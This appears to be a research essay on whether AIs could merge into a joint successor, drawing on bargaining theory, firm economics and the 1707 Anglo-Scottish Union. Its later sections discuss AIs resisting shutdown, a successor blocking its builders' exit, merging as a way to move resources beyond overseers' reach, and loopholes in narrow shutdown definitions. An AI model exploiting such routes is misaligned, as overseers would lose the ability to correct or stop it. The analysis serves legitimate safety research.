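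Suppose a ruler takes 30 of an output of 100, and his subjects would produce 150 if he gave up power. They could pay him 40 to step down and keep 110, so everyone would gain. But once he stepped down, he could no longer make them pay. If he kept power and promised to take only 40, they couldn't be sure he wouldn't take more after they had invested. Acemoglu points out both problems because solving only one isn't enough.

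Rulers and subjects deal with each other repeatedly, so reputation can be enough to sustain some promises. In Acemoglu's model, sustaining them may even require a tax that discourages investment, because without it people would produce so much that the ruler would gain more by seizing the output than by keeping his word.

A laboratory experiment in *The Political Coase Theorem* broadly supports the theory. Groups reached better outcomes when players had more ways to commit, even when only some players could commit and when others had to give up power to make use of that ability. Such experiments show that the mechanism works among people playing for modest stakes, but they don't measure how often it explains bad government.

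Any AI that becomes strong enough to ignore the courts would face this problem. Weaker agents would have little reason to invest in dealings with it, because it could later take whatever they produced. It could reassure them by handing its power to a joint successor that gave fixed weights to its goals and theirs. Unlike a ruler who steps down, it would not depend on their gratitude for its share.

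### Whether bargaining or enforcement is the harder part

Before the agents can build the successor, they have to agree on its weights. Dai introduced the two countries while defending his view that enforcement is usually the bigger obstacle, after a critic had named war as a case where the hard part is agreeing on terms. The critic then suggested an answer to his own objection, which was that if both sides knew who would win, and knew that they both knew, they would settle and avoid the losses of fighting. AIs might be better than people at reaching this shared knowledge.

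Dai replied with the example of the die roll, which shows that shared knowledge isn't enough if the loser can break the deal. His other example was academia, where he thought researchers put too much effort into publishing papers because universities can easily enforce an agreement to reward publications, but not one to reward work on the most important problems.

Others in the discussion mentioned further obstacles. The two sides might disagree about how much they would lose in a war as well as who would win, and AIs that were better at detecting lies might also be better at lying. A government might also want a war that gave it more power while ordinary people suffered.

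Fearon's account gives some support to both sides of this argument. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It was willing to compromise, but Russia saw no need to. The Japanese couldn't correct Russia's mistake by describing their strength, because Russia would have expected them to exaggerate. Revealing their plans would have helped Russia defeat them.

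Private information explains long wars less well. Powell cites Fearon's finding that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After a few years of fighting, both sides usually know each other's strength quite accurately. Powell also argues that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims. In cases like these, better information wouldn't have been enough to produce a settlement, which supports Dai's emphasis on enforcement.

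### What private information costs

A joint successor can enforce a deal that its builders have found, but they may fail to find one even when it exists. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that when a seller and a buyer each know only their own value for an object, no bargaining procedure can ensure that they trade exactly when the buyer values it more. The result holds if either can refuse to take part, no outsider subsidises the deal, and the two ranges of possible values overlap and have no gaps.

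The buyer and seller each gain by misrepresenting what the item is worth to them. A seller who would accept 20 may hold out for 40. A procedure can make honesty worthwhile only by giving both sides enough of the gains, and these rewards add up to more than the trade produces. If each side's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, an outsider would have to add about 16.7 on average to cover the shortfall, as much as the average gain from efficient trading.

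Without that subsidy, the best available procedure lets them trade only if the buyer values the object at least 25 more than the seller does. A simple game achieves this: both name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose the object is worth 50 to the seller and 70 to the buyer. In equilibrium, the seller asks for about 58 and the buyer offers 55, so they miss a gain of 20. Over all possible values, they miss about 44% of the worthwhile trades. The missed trades are those with the smallest gains, so they lose only about 16% of the total possible gains.

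Merger talks involve the same kind of hidden information, because each agent knows more than its partner about its own goals and how well it could do alone. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa (2026) studies deals over several assets at once and gives mergers as an example. An agent that exaggerates its strength may get more weight in the successor, but it risks ending the talks.

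The impossibility depends on the assumption that an extra unit of money is worth the same to a trader however much the trader has. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops this assumption and shows that efficient trade is then possible if the traders' preferences don't depend too strongly on their private information. Agents can also avoid the problem by agreeing on terms before they learn anything private, though they may then fix their weights too early.

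Dai suggested that AIs could instead inspect their own utility functions and use a formula to calculate a fair deal. This works only if each AI reports its function honestly. The theorem already allows for a trusted mediator who receives confidential reports from both sides, so a machine that only collected reports would not help. A machine that could inspect each AI and confirm its goals and resources would remove the private information. If the machine revealed only the resulting weights, the AIs could avoid having to expose their plans, which was Japan's problem.

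### Why one permanent bargain can be harder

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argues that states considering a treaty must first agree on one of many possible deals and then enforce it. If they expect the deal to last, each has a stronger reason to keep its promises, but bargaining can be harder because each also has a stronger reason to delay signing in the hope of better terms.

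Suppose cooperation would give Alice and Bob 5 each per period. Alice could refuse for one period, losing 5, in the hope that Bob would then let her have 6 per period from then on. If a gain one period later counts 0.95 times as much, the extra 1 per period is worth 19 now, so refusing is worthwhile if she thinks the chance that Bob will give way is above about 26%. If a gain one period later counts only 0.8 times as much, the extra is worth 4, and she should accept 5 now even if Bob would certainly give way.

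A merger with fixed weights is the most durable deal, so any concession on the weights is permanent. In a series of small trades, someone who does badly in one can ask for better terms in the next, and both sides learn from experience what the other will accept. Because a merger doesn't allow this, Alice and Bob both have reason to hold out for better weights, and they may delay until the shift in power they wanted to avoid has begun.

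AIs that can make binding commitments could still fail at this stage. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) considers two AIs that can each commit to demands before they negotiate, for example over what a jointly trained successor's instructions should contain. One may hurry to commit first, and the other may refuse to learn about that commitment so that the knowledge can't influence its own choice. As in the merge game, the talks fail if the demands are incompatible. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that bargaining problems might persist even between superintelligent agents that do what their developers want.

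### The Union of England and Scotland

The Union of 1707 is one of the closest historical parallels to a merger with fixed weights. England and Scotland had shared a monarch since 1603 but kept separate parliaments. By 1704, Scotland had asserted a right to choose a different successor to Queen Anne, which alarmed England during its war with France. The English Parliament responded in 1705 by threatening to block Scotland's main exports. England wanted a secure succession, and many Scots wanted lasting access to English and colonial markets. But as long as there were two parliaments, either could repeal its promises.

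The treaty replaced both parliaments with one. The English negotiators first offered Scotland 38 seats in the House of Commons, and the two sides settled on 45 out of 558, or about 8%. Scotland had perhaps a sixth of the combined population, but its quota of the land tax was about a fortieth of the total. Scotland also received 16 seats in the House of Lords and a payment of about £398,000, called the Equivalent. The payment compensated Scotland for taking on part of England's debt and repaid investors in a failed Scottish colony in Panama. Historians disagree about how far threats and payments to Scottish politicians influenced the vote to accept the treaty.

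Scotland also received guarantees about matters on which its 45 members would always be outvoted. Its highest civil court was to remain "in all time coming", and the new parliament could change Scottish private law only for the evident benefit of people in Scotland. A separate act protected the Presbyterian government of the Church of Scotland. The treaty exempted Scottish malt from tax for the rest of the war.

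Disputes began within a few years. In 1712, Parliament restored the right of landowners and other patrons to choose parish ministers, which many Presbyterians considered a breach of the Union. Conflict over this right helped split the Church of Scotland in 1843, when about a third of its ministers left. Parliament did not abolish the right until 1874. In 1713, Parliament extended the malt tax to Scotland before Britain had formally made peace with Spain. Scottish peers proposed dissolving the Union, and the House of Lords rejected the motion by only four votes. After the Jacobite rising of 1745, Parliament abolished the hereditary courts of Scottish landowners, which the treaty had protected as property, though it paid compensation.

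The Scots had no reliable way to enforce the guarantees. In a 1953 case about Queen Elizabeth's title, Scotland's most senior judge, Lord Cooper, questioned whether Parliament had unlimited power to change the treaty, but he found no authority for the courts to decide whether the government had broken it by using that title. Scotland had given up the parliament that could have retaliated, much as Acemoglu's ruler gives up power and then depends on others to keep paying him.

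Even so, many of the promises lasted. The Court of Session, a separate legal system and a Presbyterian national church all survive. The Union prevented another war between an English and a Scottish state, although the Jacobite risings drew some support from Scots who wanted to end the Union. The Equivalent was easier to rely on than the guarantees because England paid it near the start of the Union.

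Unlike a legislature, a joint successor takes account of how much each side gains or loses. If all 513 members from England and Wales opposed a measure, the 45 Scottish members lost, however much it mattered to Scotland, unless they could win support by trading their votes on other measures. A successor that weighted Scotland against England and Wales at 45 to 513 would adopt the measure if Scotland's gain were more than about 11 times the loss to England and Wales, measured on the agreed scales.

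Parliament could also change the weights. Union with Ireland in 1801 added 100 members, which reduced Scotland's share to just under 7%, and a reform in 1832 gave Scotland eight more seats. A successor that reliably kept its original objective could not revise the weights after its builders had gone.

Scots also still had wishes of their own after the Union, and in 2014 they voted on whether to leave it, choosing to stay by 55% to 45%. After value fusion, no separate agents would remain to hold such a vote, so the agents have to settle before they merge whether their successor may divide again, and on what terms.

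## What each agent risks by merging

A merger can raise the total gains and still leave one agent worse off. By the time the successor divides the gains, that agent no longer has the power to object, so it should refuse such a merger unless the successor's design protects it.

### A successor that serves only one of its builders

The paperclip and staple AIs, which each get a utility of 1 only if their item fills 60% of the universe, show how this can happen. Suppose a successor with all their resources could make enough paperclips with probability 0.90 or enough staples with probability 0.88, while a war would give each AI a 0.30 chance of success. A successor that maximizes the sum of their utilities would make paperclips. Total expected utility would rise from 0.60 to 0.90, but the staple AI's would fall from 0.30 to 0, so it refuses to merge.

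Dai concluded that two AIs that are both rational by the standards of decision theory might only be willing to merge into one that isn't. He thought decision theory describes how individuals choose, but a merged AI has to represent a group. The staple AI wants a successor that will sometimes make staples even though paperclips have better odds, and the two AIs could design such a successor in several ways.

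They could choose weights that make the successor indifferent, about 0.494 on paperclips and 0.506 on staples, so that both goals score 0.445. If the successor also tosses a coin to break ties, the paperclip AI expects 0.45 and the staple AI 0.44, and both prefer this to war. But the tie depends on knowing the odds exactly. If the chance of making enough paperclips rises to 0.91 before the toss, the successor makes paperclips for certain. It also has to stick to the result of the toss, even if later evidence favours the other goal.

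The AIs don't need a tie if they merge before anyone knows which goal will be easier. Suppose one goal will turn out to have a 0.90 chance of success and the other 0.50, and each is equally likely to be the easier one. A successor that weights the goals equally will pursue whichever turns out to be easier, so each AI expects a 0.45 chance that its goal is achieved. If they tossed a coin between the goals at the start, each would expect only 0.35, because the successor would be stuck with the harder goal half the time. Merging early gives each AI an equal chance of having its goal pursued, as a lottery would, but once they learn which goal is easier, the AI with the harder goal would refuse equal weights.

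Another remedy is to hold the lottery first and then build the winner's successor. A machine that already holds both AIs' resources has to run the lottery, so that the loser can't back out. It must follow a fixed procedure, because a machine that maximised the sum of their utilities would skip the lottery and choose paperclips.

The lottery can be uneven. The paperclip AI will accept any chance of winning above one third, and the staple AI any chance above about 34%, because those chances match what each expects from war.

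Instead of maximising a fixed sum, the successor could follow the Nash bargaining rule, which maximises the product of the two AIs' gains over what they expect from war. This product is highest when paperclips have a 49.6% chance of being chosen, so the successor has a reason to hold a lottery. But once the lottery has picked paperclips, the staple AI's goal has no chance, so a successor that applied the rule again would hold another lottery. The successor must therefore use the rule once to choose a complete plan, and then carry out that plan.

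The result also depends on when the successor applies the Nash rule. If the odds turn out to be 0.90 and 0.50, applying it only after learning which goal is easier would give each AI about 0.32 on average, compared with 0.45 from equal weights.

*Rational Bargaining* (Peitler 2023) finds that the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty conflict with both the Nash rule and its main rival, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. Under those axioms, the successor has no positive reason to hold a lottery. Peitler uses the axioms to derive relative utilitarianism, which rescales the parties' utilities to a common range and then adds them. If that range runs from zero chance to each AI's best possible chance, paperclips and staples score the same, and the successor needs a tie-break again.

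Differing beliefs can cause a similar refusal because an efficient successor must judge each agent's interests by that agent's own beliefs, as *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) shows.

For some groups of agents, no choice of weights in the merged agent makes every member better off. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) represents an agent by the probabilities it gives to possible outcomes, and measures its welfare by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs. The paper proves that a weighted average of the agents' probabilities cannot make every agent better off than its own probabilities would. It compares such an average to choosing a dictator at random, which can badly hurt any agent that strongly disagrees with the one chosen.

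Merging agents by multiplying their probabilities instead of averaging them can benefit everyone, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes. Suppose Alice gives three outcomes probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1%, and Bob gives them 95%, 1% and 4%. With equal weights, the combined agent gives them about 96%, 2% and 2%. Alice's and Bob's expected scores both rise from −0.224 to −0.207, because the combined agent gives the outcome they both favour a higher probability than either of them does. With only two outcomes, the combined probability always lies between theirs, so at least one of them loses.

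Lee and colleagues developed this model to study competing tendencies inside a neural network. It compares merging with each agent getting its own way, whereas the alternative for Dai's AIs is to fight each other. A lottery can therefore benefit both of Dai's AIs even though it can't benefit every agent in the model. Still, the model suggests that agents with little in common will gain from merging mainly when staying separate is bad for them.

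### Merging now or waiting

Two agents that merge can't later undo the merger, as they could end a contract or let it lapse, because they no longer exist. Their successor has no reason to divide itself if it believes it has the right goals, so a mistake in those goals could be permanent.

Suppose Alice and Bob gain 3 per period from merging if they stated the agreed objective correctly. If they made a mistake, they still gain 3 in the first period but lose 5 in every later one. The chance of a mistake is 30%, and waiting one period would reveal it. Gains and losses one period later count 0.9 times as much.

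A correct merger is worth 3/0.1 = 30. A mistaken one is worth 3 − 5 × 0.9/0.1 = −42. The two choices are therefore worth:

- **Merging now:** 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 42 = 8.4
- **Waiting, then merging only if there is no mistake:** 0.9 × 0.7 × 30 = 18.9

If Alice and Bob compared merging only with staying separate forever, they would merge at once, since merging is worth 8.4 and staying separate is worth 0. They would lose more than half of what they could have had by waiting. Merging now is the best choice only if the chance of a mistake is below one in fifteen. If they could also correct the mistake, waiting would be worth 27.

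Waiting is valuable mostly because the agents can't undo the merger. If they could merge now and separate without loss after one period, they would gain 3 in that period whatever happened, then stay merged only if the objective was correct. This would be worth 3 + 18.9 = 21.9, which is more than waiting is worth.

The two agents may not face the same risk. If the mistake is only in the description of Alice's goals, the successor could devote half its effort to something she doesn't value while serving Bob well. Bob might even gain, for instance if the goal wrongly attributed to her is closer to his own. Alice would then have good reason to delay the merger, but Bob would have little reason to help her look for the mistake.

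Waiting has risks too. The agents might learn which of their goals is easier to achieve, as in the paperclip example, or one might grow strong enough to reject terms it would have accepted earlier. Waiting may also reveal nothing, since some mistakes might show only once a successor is making real decisions.

### Trials, partial mergers and the right to leave

Alice and Bob could learn from a small merger before committing everything. Suppose they can discover the mistake only by running a successor, and gains and losses are proportional to the resources they give it. They permanently hand over one fifth of their resources now, and the rest a period later if all goes well. The first part is worth 0.2 × 8.4 = 1.68 and the second 0.8 × 18.9 = 15.12, for a total of 16.8, twice the 8.4 from merging completely at once.

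A smaller trial would be worth more, as long as it revealed the same mistakes. But a successor that controls a few factories may never face the decisions it would face if it controlled everything. It might also behave well only until the trial ended.

While the trial lasts, Alice and Bob have to deal with a third agent, the successor. They must agree on what it may use, what it may buy from them and what happens to its profits. They can also exploit it by giving it their worst equipment or keeping the most valuable opportunities for themselves. Partial mergers therefore bring back some of the bargaining and monitoring that merging was meant to remove.

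A full merger with an exit clause avoids the problem of scale, but someone has to be able to use the clause after the merger. Alice and Bob could store copies of themselves for this purpose, along with a record of what each contributed. Suppose storage reduces the merger's value by 1 per period. If the clause expires after the first period, the merger is worth 21.9 − 1 = 20.9, still more than the 18.9 from waiting. If the clause lasts as long as the merger, the expected reduction is 7.3, and the merger is worth only 14.6. A permanent clause would make sense only if serious mistakes could still appear after the first period.

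The clause must also state who can invoke it. If both copies have to agree, Bob's can block an exit when the mistake harms only Alice. If either can leave alone, Alice's copy can threaten to leave unless the successor gives her goals more weight, a threat that is strongest when a split would do the most damage. The successor may then avoid investments that would be worth little after a split. Bob would also worry about Alice getting her weapons back. Alice and Bob could allow an exit only after certain kinds of failure, but they would then have to describe those failures in advance, as in an ordinary contract.

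These threats need not cause the merger to collapse. Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, studies players who can repeatedly form and dissolve binding agreements. Forming an agreement requires the consent of everyone it covers. Dissolving it also requires everyone's consent in one version of the model, while in the other a single member can end it. Heitzig proves that in both versions, an agreement covering all players lasts forever once reached, however much or little they care about the future. Anyone who would later want to break up the group could already have broken up a smaller agreement within it, so they would not have signed the larger one.

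Heitzig assumes that players can compensate each other with payments of any size. Dai's staple AI gains nothing from a payment that leaves it below 60% of the universe, so the result may not apply to it. Heitzig also assumes that players know what each agreement will bring, while Alice and Bob want an exit clause because they might have described their goals wrongly. The model therefore gives some reason to think that members won't leave merely to get better terms, but it doesn't show that an exit clause would work if they discovered such a mistake.

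The break-up clause also works only if the successor lets its builders use it. If the successor's objective is mistaken, it will have the same reason to prevent a break-up as to resist any other change to its goals. Developers face this problem with any AI they may need to shut down.

### AIs that people can correct

An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed that researchers look for ways to build such AIs. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* explains why this is difficult: an AI with almost any goal will try to avoid being shut down, because shutdown would make it less likely to achieve that goal.

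Dai argued in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that corrigibility would seemingly make it impossible for an AI to merge with one that isn't corrigible in the same way. Suppose Alice is corrigible and Bob isn't. If people can shut down or change the joint successor, Bob's resources come under the control of people he has no reason to trust. If they can't, Alice has helped move her resources out of their control.

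Dai worried that if merging gives AIs a large advantage, corrigible AIs that can't merge could lose to competitors that can. An AI safety approach that aims to keep AIs competitive would therefore also have to preserve their ability to coordinate with other AIs. Otherwise developers would be under pressure to give up human control.

The successor could perhaps inherit the constraint, and Bob might accept this if the chance of a shutdown was small enough. Suppose he gets 2 per period alone, which is worth 20 at a discount factor of 0.9, and would get 3 per period from the merger. If a shutdown would leave him with nothing, he gains from merging if the chance of one is below about 5.6% per period. He could accept a much higher chance if a shutdown would return his resources. Alice and Bob would then disagree over the terms of the merger, although Bob would probably demand far more to let Alice's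 overseers rewrite the successor's goals, since they could turn his own resources against him.

Some designs already require an agent to pass the constraint on. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that must not build sub-agents that nobody can shut down, and whose successors must also accept shutdown. The design gives the agent an incentive to protect the part of its reward function that contains this behaviour. The proof relies on several conditions, including surroundings that are not actively hostile to a successful shutdown. If such a design worked, Alice would insist that any joint successor accept shutdown, and she would not merge if Bob refused. This would preserve human control, but it would not address Dai's worry about competition.

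A weaker requirement would make merging easier by leaving a loophole. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes the original, broad idea of corrigibility, which includes preserving and repairing safety measures, from a narrower problem. An AI solves the narrower problem if it shuts down when someone presses a button and doesn't try to influence whether anyone presses it. Alice could meet the first condition by shutting down on request after a successor had taken all her resources. Under the stricter requirement in *Human Control* (2023), an instruction to shut down must also shut down the agent's subagents. Applying that requirement to a joint successor would close the loophole but restore the conflict with Bob.

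Alice's overseers could also decide whether she merges. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that a corrigible agent would prefer to build other agents that share its overseer's preferences, even if it doesn't fully share them itself. Researchers have built a broader hope on this idea, that an AI that starts out roughly corrigible can be improved safely by trial and error. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes Christiano's idea but disputes the broader hope. If Christiano is right, Alice would ask her overseers before merging. They might agree in return for a share of control, but they would then bear the risk that the terms were wrong.

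If Bob also has human overseers, both groups could have the right to shut down the successor, which would make a shutdown more likely. If each group independently had a 4% chance of ordering one in any period, the combined chance would be about 7.8%. In the example above, Bob would accept the merger if only one group had this right, but not if both did. Sharing the power to change the successor's goals would be harder still, because the two groups might want opposite changes.

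Alice could instead remain separate and trade with Bob. If contracts can achieve nearly as much as a merger, corrigible AIs lose little by not merging, and Dai's concern about competition is less serious. But if Alice's human overseers can change her at any time, she can't prove to Bob that she will keep a contract, however carefully he inspects her program. The overseers would have to bind themselves too, perhaps by accepting legal liability for the contracts she signs.

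AIs that would each wait for human approval on their own may stop waiting when they compete. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) describes two countries whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for approval, each gets a payoff of 6. If both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so both waiting and both acting are equilibria, even though either system would wait if the other were switched off.

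A joint successor that maximised the total would wait, since the total is 12 if both systems wait and 6 otherwise. Merging could therefore support human control by ending the race between the two systems.

Merging could also weaken the successor's reason to ask a human before acting. In the single-agent version of the game, an AI that is unsure whether an action will help or harm gains by letting a human decide, provided the human is likely enough to judge correctly. Agrawal and colleagues show that if the AI's uncertainty is normally distributed, it waits for the human only when the size of the benefit or harm it expects is no more than the variance divided by twice a measure of human error. With a variance of 4 and an error measure of 1, the limit is 2. Two AIs with independent estimates of this variance, each expecting a benefit of 1.5, would therefore both wait. If they merged and combined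 their evidence, the variance would fall to 2 and the limit to 1, so their successor would act without asking.

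## Coordination costs that remain inside a merged agent

After a merger, the joint successor still has to run everything that Alice and Bob owned. The earlier comparison of merging with contracting set this cost, *m*, at 0.5 per period, against 2 for contracting. Dai's argument depends on *m* staying low even when the successor becomes very large. Coase thought that companies don't achieve this, because each additional transaction costs a growing firm more to organise. A joint successor escapes the problem if the only cause is that employees have goals of their own, but it may face some of the same limits if there are other causes.

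### Why a large firm can't simply copy small ones

Williamson (2014), in *The limits of firms*, asked why a large firm can't do everything that a collection of small firms can do, and more. Suppose twelve firms merge. The new head office could let each business run as before and step in only when joint action would raise total profit. The merged firm would then always do at least as well as the twelve separate firms, and sometimes better. Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*, explains that Williamson called this policy selective intervention. Williamson argued that if firms could follow it, a single firm would organise all economic activity.

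In *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, the economist Robin Hanson imagined turning a dozen public companies into divisions of one company while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Each division would publish the same accounts, its manager would have the same pay contract, and investors could buy shares tied to that division alone. The chief executive would usually leave the divisions alone. Hanson thought profit data showed that the largest firms are too big, and he wondered why they don't adopt this arrangement instead of breaking up.

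As *Another Cost of Selective Intervention* (Klein, 2006) describes it, Williamson's answer is that the head office can't make a believable promise to stay out, which resembles Grossman and Hart's point about ownership. Suppose Bob owns a workshop and can make an improvement that raises its profit by 10 but takes effort worth 4 to him. He makes it and gains 6. If Alice buys the workshop, she can promise that he will still receive its profit. But she now controls the accounts, and once he has done the work she can charge the workshop 8 towards the costs of her head office. Bob would then lose 2, so if he expects this, he won't make the improvement.

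A head office with the power to intervene also attracts lobbying. Managers argue for bigger budgets and distort the figures their superiors rely on. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts called the resulting losses influence costs. If twelve division managers each spend 1 per period on lobbying, and the head office's interventions gain only 10 in total, the company would do better to split up.

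Hanson suspected that most chief executives could run their firms as loose collections of divisions but don't want to. A chief executive who rarely intervened would have little to do and should arguably earn less than the division managers, which is awkward for the person with the highest status. The economist Arnold Kling suggested on Econlib (2009) that chief executives are also biased towards thinking they can do better than decentralised decision-makers. Another reason he suggested was the danger that one unit of a decentralised company takes a risk that sinks the rest, as happened at the insurer AIG.

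### Which of these problems a shared goal removes

Most of these explanations depend on people wanting different things. If Bob shared Alice's goal, he would make the improvement because 10 is more than 4, regardless of whose accounts showed the profit. The table applies the same reasoning to the other explanations, and to two that Hanson took from a review of Williamson's work: staff who don't understand what the company is doing, and reports that lose accuracy as they pass through layers of management.

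| Problem in a large firm | If every part has the same goal |
|---|---|
| Managers make less effort because the head office can take the gains | Disappears |
| Managers lobby and shade their figures | Disappears |
| The head office intervenes to protect its pay or status | Disappears, though it may still overrate its own judgement |
| Staff don't understand the plan or their part in it | Remains |
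| Reports lose accuracy on the way up | Deliberate distortion disappears, but summaries still leave things out |
| Units take risks that are dangerous only in combination | Remains if the units don't know about each other's risks |

Research on organisations is similarly divided. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) describes one strand on motivating agents with different objectives and a less developed one on coordinating agents who can process only limited information. Merging deals with the differing objectives, but the merged agent must still coordinate parts that have this limit.

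Even results that seem to be about information can depend on differing goals. In *When does coordination require centralization*, Alonso and colleagues (2008) study a company whose division managers know their local conditions but are self-interested and can say whatever they like to headquarters. A greater need for coordination improves communication between the divisions but worsens communication with headquarters, so decentralisation can be better even when coordination is extremely important. Managers who wanted the same thing as headquarters would have no reason to mislead it, so this result is not a reason for a joint successor to decentralise.

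### Hanson and Dai on shared values

Hanson doubted that shared values would help as much as Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* suggests. The paper considers emulations, which are software copies of human brains. Shulman argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. The group could test its members exhaustively and inspect their software to confirm their loyalty. To stop their values from drifting, it could delete each copy after a short period of work and replace it with a fresh copy of the same saved state.

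In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that many other factors influence coordination and that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination." He didn't list those factors, but he gave several reasons to think that sharing values is expensive:

- Organisms and human organisations share values closely on small scales, as in one brain or one team, but much less on large ones.
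- When the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may diverge too, and it could be expensive to detect and correct this.
- A group that keeps replacing its members with fresh copies loses what they have learned. The single copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist.
- Property rights, contracts and trade can already provide most of the gains that Shulman expected from shared values, and cheaply.

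Hanson concluded that organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than today's, but that Shulman's argument did not imply they would grow to include a whole civilisation.

The first reason is weak evidence about software. Evolution and employers have never been able to copy values exactly from one mind to another, so the failure of large groups to share values doesn't show that AIs would fail too. The second reason is more serious, because a successor with many learning parts would have to keep checking them all for drift. If this adds 1 per period to its costs, *m* rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and the most that Alice and Bob should pay to merge falls from 30 to 10.

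Suppose one copy of an agent scores 10 at engineering and 4 at negotiation, another scores 4 and 10, and a generalist scores 8 at both. Giving each specialist the job it does best yields 20 points, compared with 16 from two copies of the generalist. The specialists are worth having only if keeping their goals aligned loses less than 4 points.

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, accepted that emulations face this trade-off. But he thought that copies of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, could probably specialise without their values diverging. He gave no evidence for this claim, which depends on whether designers can keep an AI's goals separate from the rest of what it learns. Hanson thought it far from obvious that anyone can separate the two in large minds in general.

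Dai mainly argued that private information makes separate agents miss good deals, and that a shared goal removes this problem. For example, a monopolist can't rely on buyers to say what they would pay, so it sets one price for everyone and loses some worthwhile sales. Copies of one AGI could ask each other and expect honest answers because they share a goal.

Dai expected merged monopolies to use this honesty to charge each other efficient prices. Suppose one monopoly makes a component for 20 and sells it to a second, which uses one in each machine and has no other costs. The second can sell 80 machines at a price of 20, and one fewer for each 1 it adds to the price. If each maximizes its own profit, the component sells for 60, the machine sells for 80, and customers buy 20 machines. The firms earn profits of 800 and 400, or 1,200 together. A joint successor would have its component division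 charge the true cost of 20, then price the machine at 60, sell 40 and earn 1,600.

Separate firms could reach the same total by agreeing on a component price of 20 plus a fixed fee, which the divisions of a joint successor don't need. But to set the fee, the supplier has to know how much the machine maker can afford, and the machine maker has a reason to hide it.

### The costs that Shah thought would remain

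In the discussion of Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that a shared goal doesn't remove the coordination costs that come from communication or from different parts being good at different things. When he worked at large companies, he found the company's plan, so far as it had one, too large and complex to understand easily, though his own aims didn't conflict with the company's. Even perfectly loyal agents might do best without each understanding the whole plan, because explaining it to everyone would take too much communication.

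Agents with the same goal can still fail to coordinate. Suppose the joint successor has two identical repair crews and two broken machines. Repairing each machine is worth 10 and takes one crew. If the crews can't communicate and have no rule for choosing a machine, each picks at random, and half the time they both go to the same one. The expected value is then 15 instead of 20, so the crews should communicate if doing so uses resources worth less than 5. A rule agreed beforehand, such as sending the first crew to the northern machine, would use even fewer resources, but the successor can't have a rule ready for every situation.

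*Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* supports Shah's point with the example of doily makers who know that they have customers somewhere but have difficulty finding them. Makers who wanted the same things as their customers still wouldn't know where those customers are.

Dai answered with Hanson's idea of divisions. If every manager and worker had the same goal, a large organisation could let each division run like a separate company and coordinate them only where this helped. Costs unrelated to values then couldn't make one large organisation less efficient than many small ones. The centre would have no reason to interfere for its own benefit, so the commitment problem that prevents selective intervention in ordinary firms would disappear.

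This reply also means that communication costs alone are a weak objection to merging. Two agents that trade also have to communicate, and the joint successor can let its two halves exchange the same messages Alice and Bob would have exchanged, without the bluffing. It needs extra communication only when it wants closer coordination, and it can decide each time whether the benefit justifies the extra communication. The reply fails if the centre misjudges when to intervene, and even a loyal centre could do so if it is overconfident.

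Shah pointed out that divisions of one organisation survive or fail together. Separate companies compete, and their successes and failures show which of them work well. Dai replied that each division could keep its own accounts, so the organisation could close one that lost money and didn't benefit the others enough to justify keeping it. But Shah had assumed that each division would become the only supplier in its field, which would leave nothing to compare it with. A joint successor could run rival divisions to get that comparison, though this would duplicate some work. If the divisions were all copies of the same system, they might also share the same mistakes.

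Shah guessed that this effect was small, and by the end of the exchange he was more convinced that agency costs are significantly larger than the others. Dai remained somewhat uncertain because of Hanson's remark about value matching. He had asked Hanson what the other factors were but got no answer. Neither of them measured how much each kind of cost contributes, so it remains unclear how large a successor could grow before the remaining costs mattered.

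### Knowledge that can't reach the centre

Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* describes one such factor. It replied to the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who had argued that a well-informed planning board could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek objected that no board could have the necessary information. Much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which vehicle is about to make a journey half-empty, or who has spare stock to cover an interruption in supplies. The people on the spot may be unable to put what they know into words, and the information may be out of date by the time it reaches the board.

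In Hayek's account, prices let people act on such knowledge without collecting it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, even if they don't know why it is scarce.

Hayek's argument applies even when no one is selfish, because a perfectly loyal shopkeeper may still be unable to tell headquarters everything she has noticed about her customers. But a joint successor could let the part of itself in the shopkeeper's position decide, knowing that this part would use its discretion for the shared goal. Local knowledge is therefore a reason for a successor to delegate, and it counts against merging only if delegation within one agent works worse than trade between two.

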